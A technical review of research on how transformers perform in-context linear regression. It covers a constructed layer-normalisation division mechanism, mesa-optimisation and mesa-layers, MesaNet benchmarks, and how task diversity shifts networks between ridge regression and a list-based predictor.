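Akyürek and colleagues' hand-built ridge update uses layer normalisation to divide. In two papers from 2026, Hagiwara looked for the same operation in trained transformers. The July paper constructs a small network that computes least squares by formula and compares it with ten trained networks. The November paper repeats the comparison with masked attention.

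The task is regression with one input and an intercept. For a new input u, OLS predicts

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the examples, V is the average of (x − x̄)², and C is the average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ). In the three-point example, x̄ = 2, ȳ = 3.333, V = 2/3 and C = 1. The slope is 1.5, and the prediction for a new input of 4 is 6.333. (It was 6.571 for a line through the origin.) With a single input, V is a number and not a matrix, so one division is enough.

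### From the prompt to C/V

The network has two layers of linear attention with two heads each, four activations per position and no feed-forward networks. Each layer normalises the output of its attention and then adds it to the residual stream. A final linear map takes the activations at every position as input.

At each position, the construction starts with the activations

(1, x/k, y/k, √2 − x/k − y/k),

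where k is a large number. The position of the new input holds u in place of x and zero in place of y.

The first layer subtracts the averages of x and y. Attention multiplies the column of ones by the other columns, which gives the sums of x and y over the examples. It also writes N and approximately −N, where N is the number of examples, into the outer two activations. These large entries fix the standard deviation at N/√2, so the normalisation turns the sums into averages. Adding the result to the residual stream leaves (x − x̄)/k and (y − ȳ)/k in the middle two activations.

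In layer two, one head computes C from these centred values and multiplies it by the position's own x − x̄. The other head computes V. Together they produce

(V, C(x − x̄)/(√2k), −C(x − x̄)/(√2k), −V).

The entries average zero, and the middle two are so small that the standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2. Normalising the vector therefore divides C by V:

(√2, (C/V)(x − x̄)/k, −(C/V)(x − x̄)/k, −√2).

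With k = 1,000 and a new input of 4, the three-point example gives (0.6667, 0.001414, −0.001414, −0.6667). Layer normalisation divides these values by their standard deviation, 0.4714, to give (1.414, 0.0030, −0.0030, −1.414). The third activation in the residual stream already holds −ȳ/k = −0.003333, so adding the third normalised value gives −0.006333. Multiplying by an output weight of −1,000 gives 6.333.

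If the inputs are twice as large, V rises to 2.667 and C to 2. For a new input of 8, the vector is (2.667, 0.005657, −0.005657, −2.667), with a standard deviation of 1.886. The normalised vector is the same as before, and so is the prediction. Both the single layer of linear attention and the Newton iteration with a fixed starting value failed on doubled inputs.

The construction depends on a large k. With k = 1, the middle entries grow to ±1.414 and dominate the standard deviation, and layer two would predict 4.61. Hagiwara notes that a large k makes the weights either close to zero or extremely large.

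The July version also introduces error because its attention sums over all positions, including that of the new input. In the three-point example, the inputs would add up to 10 instead of 6. The construction therefore assumes that the prompt has so many examples that one extra position hardly matters.

### Ten trained networks

Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size, each with different data and starting weights, on 5,000 prompts of 50 examples. The inputs, slopes and intercepts came from a standard Gaussian, and the noise had a variance of 0.04. The training target was the OLS prediction itself. The loss also included an ℓ1 penalty on the input and output maps, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of their weights.

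To detect the division, Hagiwara used 1,000 new prompts to measure σ, the standard deviation that layer two divides by at the position of the new input. In the construction, 1/σ is proportional to 1/V. The correlation between 1/σ and 1/V exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten networks (0.906 and 0.926). The most accurate network, with a squared error of 0.00063, had a correlation of 0.51. Another had a correlation of 0.10 and an error of 0.00074, close to the 0.00072 of run one, which Hagiwara chose for closer study.

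The correlation is also a weak test of whether the network divides by V. The variance of 50 standard Gaussian inputs has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 around 1, and many functions of V are highly correlated over such a narrow range. For V = 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the correlation between 1/V and 1/V² is 0.999, so a value above 0.9 does not show that the network divides by V itself. A low value doesn't rule out division either, because the network could divide in layer one.

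The network must use the normalisation to compute C/V exactly. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) explains that a layer of attention without normalisation is a cubic polynomial in its input. Two such layers give a polynomial of degree nine, and no polynomial equals C/V for every prompt. But a polynomial can approximate C/V closely when V stays near 1.

### A close look at run one

The input weights of run one separate the data into much the same components as the construction, but in a different order. One activation holds mostly y, one mostly the constant and one mostly x, and the fourth mixes x and y. The output map has 204 weights, one for each of the four activations at each of the 51 positions. The largest by far is for the mixed activation at the position of the new input. Hagiwara calls this activation a cell.

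Hagiwara then fitted the cell's value on 1,000 new prompts with a constant and three terms. The coefficients were −0.002 for u − x̄, −0.244 for ȳ and −0.225 for (C/V)(u − x̄). In the OLS formula, the first coefficient is zero and the other two are equal, so the match is close. The cell's correlation with the OLS prediction was −0.994, and the output weight can reverse the sign. When Hagiwara set every other output weight to zero, the network still produced nearly the least-squares line for a sample prompt.

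The OLS predictions have a variance of about 2, so the cell's correlation of 0.994 leaves a squared error of about 0.024 even with the best scaling, some 33 times that of the whole network. One step of gradient descent, which multiplies C by a constant and never divides by V, had an error of 0.043 in Hagiwara's November tests. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99, so a method without any division would look almost as good as the cell if judged by correlation.

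The cell also comes after both layers, so it reflects the network's output but reveals very little about how the network computed it. The coefficients suggest that run one departs from the construction. In the construction they should equal −1/k, so the slope coefficient of −0.225 implies a k of only 4.4. With k that small, the construction's layer two would underestimate the slope term by 5% when its true value is 2 and by 16% when it is 4. The ℓ1 penalty may be responsible, because it discourages large weights and k is the size of the output weight.

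The construction is also less accurate than the networks it is meant to explain. Including the new input in the sums distorts x̄, C and V, which causes a squared error of about 25/N² on the training distribution, or 0.01 with 50 examples. The worst of the ten trained networks had an error of 0.0027, so all of them must do something that the July construction does not.

Hagiwara acknowledges that the trained network has some other mechanism too, and suggests that the remaining cells correct the approximation. Because the accurate network has a correlation of 0.51, Hagiwara concludes that different solvers may exist at this size. Hagiwara also reports similar results without the ℓ1 penalty, and claims only that the construction is "mainly used" in some trained networks. Even this claim is based on a single run, selected for its high correlation and low error.

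The unusual training target barely changes the formula to be learned. If the networks had trained on the noisy outputs, the best predictor would have been ridge regression with λ = 0.04, which shrinks the slope by only about 0.08% with 50 examples. But noise of variance 0.04 would have obscured errors of 0.001, so we don't know whether training would have reached the same accuracy or the same mechanism.

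### What the mask changes

In the November paper, Hagiwara masks the new input out of the sums, which removes the need for many examples but not for a large k. The training setup is almost the same, except that the ℓ1 penalty applies only to the output weights. The table gives the results of both experiments. The runs are separate, so those in the same row share only their number.

| Run | July: squared error | July: correlation of 1/σ and 1/V | November: squared error | November: correlation of 1/σ and 1/V |
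|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00072 | 0.91 | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.00139 | −0.01 | 0.000269 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.00088 | 0.60 | 0.000307 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.00063 | 0.51 | 0.000101 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.00267 | 0.20 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.00165 | 0.56 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.00092 | 0.54 | 0.000096 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.00074 | 0.10 | 0.000114 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.00105 | 0.93 | 0.003176 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.00131 | 0.73 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |

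The mask made the networks much more accurate, with a median error about a ninth of the July figure, but it only slightly improved their agreement with the construction. Again only two correlations exceeded 0.9, and the median rose from 0.55 to 0.60. This time the most accurate network had a high correlation, but the next two had correlations of 0.46 and 0.35.

Hagiwara again studied run one. A single cell at the position of the new input supplied the slope, while the corresponding cells at the 50 example positions supplied a constant that did not change with the new input. Most of this result follows from the mask, which keeps information about the new input from reaching the example positions, so only the last position can respond to it. Training determined only that one of the four activations there would supply nearly all of the slope.

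A regression on ten terms showed that the network as a whole computes OLS almost perfectly. The coefficients were 1.0003 for ȳ, 1.0004 for (C/V)u and −1.0027 for (C/V)x̄, and the others were below 0.02 in absolute value. The network's separate parts resemble the construction less closely. The last cell supplies the entire prediction in the construction, but it supplied only about 5% of ȳ in the trained network. That cell also contained a term of 0.72 times ȳ/V, which is not part of the OLS formula and was cancelled by the 50 example cells.

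Hagiwara says these differences arise because many settings of the weights give the same output. The construction's example cells, added with equal weights, cannot provide the missing constant, although Hagiwara argues that they would. Each cell holds a multiple of y − ȳ − (C/V)(x − x̄), the error of the least-squares line on that example, and these errors always add up to zero. In the three-point example they are 0.167, −0.333 and 0.167.

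A different arrangement would fit the reported coefficients. Suppose every cell holds y − (C/V)x, plus some amount that is the same at all positions. Averaging the example cells and subtracting the last cell gives

ȳ − (C/V)x̄ + (C/V)u,

which is the OLS prediction, and the shared amount cancels. In the three-point example, the example cells would hold 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the last cell −6, so the result is 0.333 + 6 = 6.333. A network like this subtracts the averages at the output, although it still has to allow for them when it computes C and V. Each of the 50 example weights would be a fiftieth of the size of the last cell's weight, with the opposite sign. Hagiwara reports that the 50 weights are almost identical, but plots only their absolute values.

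The November paper also compares the network with gradient descent on the slope. With the best of five learning rates, four steps gave an error of 0.000061, close to the network's 0.000058. Hagiwara considers two layers too few for four steps, because a construction in the July paper needs three layers for two steps. But other iterative rules need fewer layers. For centred inputs with V = 0.8, two layers of GD++ can leave 0.64% of the error in the slope, compared with 0.8% after three gradient steps. Hagiwara also says the networks may have learned a closed form because they were too small for gradient descent, in which case larger networks might learn something else.

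### The missing intervention

Neither paper changes σ to see what happens to the prediction. Under the construction, doubling σ in layer two from 0.471 to 0.943 in the three-point example should halve the slope from 1.5 to 0.75 and lower the prediction from 6.333 to 4.833. Researchers could also replace σ with its value from a prompt with a different V, and they could run this test on all twenty networks, whatever their correlations. Prompts with a much wider range of V would also help distinguish division from a polynomial that approximates 1/V near V = 1 but fails further away.

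A replication study, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, has already intervened on layer normalisation in language models. It examined circuits, the small parts of a network that remain after researchers prune everything a task does not seem to need. The study saved the divisors from the original model's normalisation layers and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Without this control, normalisation had amplified the weak signals left after pruning, which made the circuits look more complete than they were.

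### Sparse weights as an aid to reading

Hagiwara used the ℓ1 penalty because different weights in linear attention can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one network stores a and b at each position, and another stores a and a + b. If a is 1 and 2 at two positions and b is 3 and 5, summing over the positions gives 3 and 8 in the first network and 3 and 11 in the second. A −1 in the second network's attention matrix subtracts the 3 from the 11 to recover the 8. The networks then behave identically, but only the first has weights that are easy to read. Méloux and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in small logic networks, where several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and a single circuit had several possible interpretations.

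The penalty favours the simpler version, but Hagiwara did not apply it to the attention matrices, where the network would have to compute C and V. Those matrices contain only 192 numbers in total, and neither paper reports their trained values. Examining those values would test the construction more directly than any of the regressions on cells.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went much further with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The circuits for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. According to *Individual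 Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually.

Small circuits are not necessarily faithful. In the replication study, pruning a sparse model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. Hagiwara's test with a single output weight avoids this particular problem because it leaves everything before the output map unchanged.

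Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, had earlier applied a sparsity penalty to an even simpler regression problem. The prompt contained one noiseless example (x₁, y₁) and a new input x, so the answer was y₁x/x₁. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, assigns each neuron a position in space and multiplies the ℓ1 penalty on each connection by the connection's length. It also swaps neurons when that shortens the important connections. Unlike Hagiwara, they penalised the attention matrices too.

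Liu and colleagues used two layers with 32 activations per position. The sparsity penalty raised the loss from 0.000072 to 0.00018 but left few active neurons. Several of these were correlated with the slope y₁/x₁, but none determined it alone. Two pairs of neurons encoded it jointly and nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues did not work out how the network computes the quotient. They had removed layer normalisation because it conflicts with sparsity, so the network had to produce the quotient with the softmax and the feed-forward layers.

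The main text and the appendix describe the data differently. The appendix's version is more plausible, with inputs between 1 and 3, so that x₁ stays away from zero. When Liu and colleagues trained another network on inputs between −1 and 1, it predicted well for large values of x₁ and badly for values near zero. An approximate division would fail in this way, but the correct slope is also most sensitive to small errors when x₁ is near zero.

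## Transformers that predict linear dynamical systems, and layers built to solve least squares

Most of the networks described so far received examples that researchers had already arranged as inputs and outputs. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers that have to find the examples in a sequence. Their main task was to predict the next state of a linear dynamical system,

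sₜ₊₁ = Wsₜ + noise.

Each state had ten components, and most sequences had 50 states. W was a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Every sequence had its own W, so the network had to infer W from the earlier states in that sequence.

As with the oscillator, any two adjacent states form a regression example. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 5 contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), which are the three-point example from the introduction. Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts that the next number is 5 × 23/15 = 7.667. When the states are vectors, the ridge estimate of W is

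(Σ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ)(Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The network makes a prediction at every position, and each new state adds an example. Solving the task well therefore requires a new matrix inverse at every position, as von Oswald explained in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning* (2023).

### The hypothesised algorithm

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that trained transformers make their predictions in three stages:

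1. An early layer copies the previous state to each position, so the position of the 5 also holds the 3.
2. Middle layers multiply the current state by the regularised inverse, giving (SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹sₜ, where the columns of S are the earlier states. In the example, this turns 5 into 5/15 = 0.333.
3. A later layer takes one gradient step from zero weights, which multiplies the result by Σ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ. This gives 23 × 0.333 = 7.667.

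With the middle stage, the gradient step gives the ridge prediction instead of the product of 5, 23 and a fixed step size. The order of multiplication also saves space, because the network needs to store only a vector as long as the state rather than the inverse or the regression weights.

The middle layers can approximate this vector, q, by repeating

q ← q + η(sₜ − (SSᵀ + λI)q).

Starting from zero with η = 0.05, q takes the values 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328 in the example. Multiplying these by 23 gives 5.75, 7.19 and 7.55, the same predictions as gradient descent on the weights after one, two and three steps. Von Oswald and colleagues also used a faster version, the Chebyshev iteration, which adds a multiple of the previous change to each step. For a condition number of 100, it takes 27 steps to bring the error below 1%, compared with 459 for gradient descent and nine for Newton's method.

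One layer of linear attention can provably perform each step. Every position uses the original earlier states as keys and values and its own q as the query, so masking later positions does not disrupt the computation. Simply stacking gradient-descent layers works less well under a mask, because the positions then hold errors from models fitted to different numbers of examples.

Von Oswald and colleagues called the learned process mesa-optimisation, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It means optimisation that a model learns to perform, as opposed to the optimisation that trains it. Here the objective is only the squared error on the sequence so far, plus a ridge penalty.

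### Evidence from linear attention

The strongest evidence comes from networks made only of linear attention. These networks received the current and previous states together at each position, so they could skip the copying stage.

With a single layer, the trained weights had the pattern of a gradient step, and the network's error matched that of one step with a tuned step size. When the step could start from learned weights instead of zero, it fit the outputs perfectly.

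With six layers, the weights were again highly structured. Von Oswald and colleagues described each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, and averaging the compressed and trained weights left the loss almost unchanged. But they found the compressed formula too convoluted to match to their construction. Lutz and colleagues later extracted a readable rule from linear-attention networks on a different task.

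For the middle stage, von Oswald and colleagues therefore relied on linear probes. The probes decoded both the next state and (SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹sₜ increasingly well in deeper layers and at later positions. The improvement with depth is better evidence than the improvement with position. Each new state makes SSᵀ larger and (SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹ smaller, so the squared error of the probe for (SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹sₜ can fall at later positions just because its target shrinks.

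The probes may also not distinguish this algorithm from GD++, which shrinks the inputs much as multiplying by the inverse does. In his talk, von Oswald called the probe figure for deep networks "a cherry picked result", although the paper reports averages over five random seeds.

As a control, the researchers trained networks on sequences that all shared one W. A network can memorise that matrix, and even a single layer did much better than a gradient step. The weights were less structured, and the probes for the inverse did worse and barely improved with depth. The signs of the algorithm therefore depend on the network having to infer W from the sequence.

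### Evidence from standard transformers

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained transformers with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, giving them one state per position. The evidence for copying is good. Attention in the first layer fell on the current and previous positions regardless of the states' values. A linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered state 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier states.

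In another version of the task, each observation the network saw contained only five numbers, computed from a hidden state of 15 numbers. At least three observations are needed to determine the hidden state, and the probes could now recover the previous four observations.

However, copying does not identify the rest of the algorithm, because the same step begins an induction head, a two-layer mechanism that researchers had earlier found in language models. An induction head then finds past states similar to the current one and averages the states that followed them. This requires a sharply nonlinear softmax, whereas the least-squares construction requires linear attention.

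To distinguish the two, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the states were high-dimensional, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the network's error. Averaging over similar states also became much less accurate as the number of dimensions grew, while least squares did not.

The probes gave much the same results as in the linear networks. The prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell along the sequence almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for similarity to the transformers. But the number of layers doesn't quite fit. The algorithm's seven steps are six for the inverse and one gradient step, while a seven-layer transformer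 uses one layer for copying and has only six left.

Ordinary regression prompts provide more distinctive evidence. Von Oswald and colleagues gave a transformer trained on dynamical systems the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, with unrelated inputs. If the network pairs all adjacent items, it will also treat each y as an input with the next x as its output. In the three-point example, these false pairs are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (5, 4). Least squares on all six pairs gives a weight of 56/52 = 1.077, so the prediction for an input of 4 is 4.31 instead of 6.571.

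Because the experiment's inputs are random, the false pairs contribute nothing on average to Σ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ, but they still double SSᵀ. The least-squares estimate therefore approaches W/2 and leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, however long the prompt is. The transformer's errors followed a curve similar to that of least squares with the false pairs, including a brief rise at the start. Inserting a separator trained for this purpose between the examples considerably improved the transformer's predictions.

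This supports the account of copying and shows that the later layers behave like least squares on the copied pairs. But the weight analysis applies only to linear attention, and none of the experiments changes the decoded vector to test whether the prediction changes with it. In the example, overwriting 0.333 with 0.4 should move the prediction from 7.667 to 9.2.

### The mesa-layer

If deep transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves it directly should do the same work in one. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. It treats keys as regression inputs and values as outputs. At position t, each head finds the matrix Φ that minimises

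½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + (λ/2)‖Φ‖²,

where the sum runs over all positions up to t. It then applies Φ to the query. The solution is the ridge formula,

Φₜ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)Rₜ, with Rₜ = (Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Each head learns its own λ. If λ is very large, Rₜ is almost a multiple of the identity matrix and the layer reduces to linear attention.

The mesa-layer starts with R₀ = I/λ and updates it for each new key using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which avoids inverting a matrix from scratch at every position. Akyürek and colleagues' construction uses the same formula but needs another group of layers for each example, whereas the mesa-layer performs all the updates in one layer by processing the sequence in order.

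On the dynamical systems, a single mesa-layer did much better than one layer of linear attention, and six linear layers nearly matched it. A network with one softmax layer for copying and one mesa-layer was more accurate than a standard transformer with seven layers. The same was true for partly observed systems and for nonlinear ones, where feed-forward layers can first compute suitable features for the regression.

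Deeper transformers approach the mesa-layer's accuracy, which von Oswald and colleagues consider further evidence for their hypothesis. This evidence is weak, because any network that learns these tasks well will approach the accuracy of least squares.

The researchers also trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Models with mesa-layers after an initial softmax layer predicted text better than those with linear attention. They essentially matched softmax models at two layers and came close at four. The researchers acknowledged that these results did not establish that standard language models perform mesa-optimisation.

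### MesaNet

The original layer was hard to scale. Each R depends on the one before, so the positions cannot be processed in parallel during training. Language models benefit from forgetting, which shrinks the influence of older examples by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each position, but in the recursive version γ shrinks the ridge penalty too. With γ = 0.99, only about a billionth of the penalty remains after 2,048 positions, and the calculation becomes unstable.

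von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved both problems by storing the two sums in the ridge formula instead of the inverse:

Gₜ = γₜGₜ₋₁ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ and Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜkₜᵀ.

H is the moment matrix, G replaces the moment vector when outputs have several components, and β sets the weight of the newest example. The output is Gₜ(Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹qₜ, where Λ is a learned diagonal penalty that does not decay.

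The layer computes (Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹qₜ by conjugate gradient, an iterative method that only requires multiplying Hₜ + Λ by vectors. These products have the same form as linear attention, so existing software can compute them for many positions at once. MesaNet therefore approaches its closed-form target iteratively, much as the hypothesised middle layers do. With 128-dimensional keys, conjugate gradient could need 128 steps for an exact answer even without rounding errors, while the standard MesaNet takes 30.

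Many heads need fewer steps. In almost every layer, the condition number grew along the sequence in one or two heads and stayed low and stable in the others. Stopping each calculation once its error was small enough reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss in performance.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They changed only the layer that mixes information between positions, and tuned the learning rate separately for each model. Gated DeltaNet is a useful comparison because it also fits a linear map from keys to values but takes only one gradient step per token, on the latest example. The table gives results for both models and a standard transformer. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other rows give accuracy in percent.

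| Test | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on long government reports | 9.80 | 9.88 | 9.69 |
| Reasoning that needs longer context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Recalling information from the prompt | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words, with 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

Solving the whole regression improved perplexity only slightly over a single gradient step, but helped more with recall and learning from examples. The transformer, which keeps every earlier token available, was still far better at recall. MesaNet predicted text better than the transformer early in a sequence and worse later. Its main disadvantage is the extra computation, since a layer that takes k solver steps needs roughly k times the arithmetic of linear attention.

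### What a built-in solver makes readable

The researchers built the least-squares formula into MesaNet's layer, so its results do not show that ordinary transformers solve least squares. In the 2023 experiments, they instead looked for the formula in networks that could have learned something else.

Building the least-squares solver into a layer makes its calculation readable. Researchers had to train probes to look for (SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹sₜ in a standard transformer, but in a mesa-layer they can print the corresponding vector, along with both moment sums, the penalty and the fitted weights. They can also calculate exactly how much each earlier position contributes to a head's output. Researchers found the difference in condition numbers between heads directly from such measurements.

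The formula does not show what the quantities in a head's regression represent. The keys, values and queries are learned functions of activations from earlier layers, and the feed-forward layers in between are as hard to interpret as in any transformer. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, Φ contains 16,384 unlabelled entries at every position. MesaNet also normalises each head's output, which removes the overall size of the least-squares prediction.

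A built-in solver also does not guarantee that the model will use it for a regression problem in its prompt. Earlier layers would have to turn the prompt's inputs into keys and its outputs into values, and researchers would still need interventions to find out whether they do. But researchers could use mesa-layers to check their probes, by comparing what a probe decodes with the vector the layer computed.

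## Training problems for which ridge regression is not the best answer

The mesa-layer has ridge regression built in, but an ordinary network has to learn it. Training favours ridge only if the regression weights come from a zero-mean Gaussian with equal variances and the noise variance is the same in every prompt. If either condition fails, a perfectly trained network computes something else. A researcher who searched it for (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the network uses no formula.

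### Weights from a finite list

Suppose the weights in every training prompt come from a list of M vectors, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴹ⁾, each equally likely, while the inputs and the noise are new each time. The best prediction still uses the average of w given the examples, so only the prior changes. Since all candidates start out equally likely, Bayes' rule makes each one's probability proportional to the probability of the observed outputs under it. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², that gives

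pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²), where Eᵢ = ‖y − Xw⁽ⁱ⁾‖²,

and the Bayes-optimal weights are ŵ = Σ pᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾. This is a closed-form solution without an inverse. It is a softmax over the list, in which candidates that fit the examples badly get little weight.

With a list of two candidate weights, 1 and 2, a noise variance of 0.25, and one example with input 1 and output 1.8, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04. The corresponding values of exp(−error/(2 × 0.25)) are 0.278 and 0.923. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77, so ŵ = 1.77. Ridge with λ = 0.25 gives 1.8/1.25 = 1.44. If the output is 3 instead, the list predictor gives 1.998 and ridge gives 2.4. The list predictor's estimate can never exceed 2, whereas the ridge estimate grows in proportion to the output.

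The two predictors nevertheless use the same summaries of the data. Expanding the squared error gives

Eᵢ = Σy² − 2w⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀXᵀy + w⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀXᵀXw⁽ⁱ⁾,

and Σy² cancels because it is the same for every candidate. That leaves the moment vector and the moment matrix, so a probe that decoded either of them would not tell a researcher which predictor the network had learned. The inverse and the probabilities pᵢ would.

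### The number of tasks at which networks change

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on lists of up to about a million weight vectors, which they call tasks. They drew each task from a standard Gaussian. The problems had eight inputs, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, and the main network had 8 layers and 128 activations per position.

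The list predictor has the lowest possible error on the listed tasks, while ridge regression has the lowest possible error on new tasks from the same Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues tested each network on both kinds of task and measured the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of each formula.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error matched that of the list predictor. The network did very well on the listed tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists, its predictions approached those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the list predictor on new tasks.

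This change was gradual, so the researchers looked for a boundary by increasing the number of prompts per task. More training should always favour the list predictor, which has the lowest training loss for a list of any length. Extra training moved the predictions away from ridge for lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but closer to ridge for lists of 32,768 or more. The boundary was the same with larger batches and with longer training. The threshold is therefore the list length at which the effect of extra training reverses, and networks begin to resemble ridge at lengths well below it.

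Above the threshold, the networks learn a solution that is not the best one for their training problems. Too little training could explain this, but giving a smaller network eight times as much data did not move its threshold, which was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Another possible explanation is that the networks store the listed vectors only approximately. To test this, Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that replaces each listed vector with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. From 8,192 tasks upwards, the transformer still did better than this predictor.

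They also averaged the parameters of small networks trained on finite lists of tasks with those of networks trained on unlimited tasks. The averaged networks worked nearly as well as the originals when the list had at least about 8,192 tasks, and much worse when the list was shorter. This suggests that networks trained on long lists find nearly the same solution as those that never see a task twice.

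Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is not optimal for such weights, even with an unlimited list of tasks, so they used a network trained on unlimited tasks as a stand-in for the best predictor. The threshold was again between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above this threshold, networks approximate the best predictor for the distribution from which the listed tasks were drawn, which is ridge only if that distribution is Gaussian.

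*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a similar pattern without noise, where the list predictor picks the candidate with the smallest squared error. On weight vectors between the listed ones, transformers did about as well as this predictor when the list was short and better when the list was long.

### Networks that pass through ridge

A network can also approach the ridge solution during training and then move away from it. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal noticed this effect in 2024, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied it in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). Carroll's team trained two-layer transformers for 150,000 steps on similar problems, with half the noise variance, and tested copies of each network saved throughout training.

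For lists of 16 to 128 tasks, the network's error on new tasks fell towards ridge regression's error, then rose to the list predictor's. The table gives the step at which the network's error on new tasks was lowest and the formula that the finished network resembled.

| Tasks in the list | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Finished network resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | List predictor |
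| 64 | 9,200 | List predictor |
| 128 | 14,700 | List predictor |
| 256 | 29,700 | Something in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 32,768 | 150,000 | Ridge |

Networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed close to ridge regression until the end of training. This boundary is far below the one Raventós and colleagues found, but these networks were shallower and wider, and the two groups defined the boundary differently.

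Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions on a task that appeared in every list. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the combined predictions of all the saved networks. The second component separated ridge from the list predictor, although the analysis had included neither formula. The predictions of networks with intermediate lists moved towards ridge along this component before turning back, so the detour affects familiar tasks too. The first two components captured only 27.5% of the variation, and the method can produce curved paths even from random walks. The researchers trusted the turning points because these coincided with the changes in error.

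### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with a result from Bayesian statistics. Compare two settings of the network's parameters, one that computes ridge and one that computes the list predictor. After n training prompts, Bayesian inference prefers the one with the lower value of

n × loss + c × log n,

where c measures complexity and is roughly an effective number of parameters. Suppose ridge has a loss that is higher by 0.01 and a complexity that is lower by 10. It is then preferred until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 prompts. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, the switch comes at about 19,800. Longer lists bring the losses of the two predictors closer together and make the list more complex to store, so the network should leave ridge later, as it did.

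To check this, the researchers estimated c by slightly perturbing the parameters of the trained networks and measuring how much the loss rose. For short lists, c increased with the number of tasks and exceeded the value for ridge at around the list length where the detour began. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, which they had not expected.

The theory also describes Bayesian inference, while networks learn by gradient descent. It implies that networks should always stop matching ridge regression eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Lack of storage space is an unlikely reason, because 362 tasks amount to 2,896 numbers and the network had 2.65 million parameters, though it would also have to compare every prompt with all the stored tasks. Carroll and colleagues considered this and other explanations, including too little training, but did not reach a conclusion.

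Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modeled a similar trade-off with three fitted constants. Their model treats a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions, with weights that shift during training. They report that it predicts transformers' outputs almost perfectly on three kinds of task, including regression. In the model, the time a network takes to switch to the list predictor grows faster than the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues had found that the step of closest approach to ridge grows more slowly, as M to the power 0.47, but that step marks only the start of the departure from ridge.

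### What a finished network may no longer show

Someone who searches only a finished network could miss a ridge solution that the network used earlier in training. With 64 tasks, a probe for the ridge weights might work on a copy saved at step 9,200 and fail at step 150,000. The finished network could also retain parts of the ridge solution that no longer affect its output. A probe could detect these parts, but changing them in an intervention would leave the output the same. Neither Raventós and colleagues nor Carroll and colleagues looked for the inverse or the probabilities pᵢ in the activations, so we don't know whether either happens.

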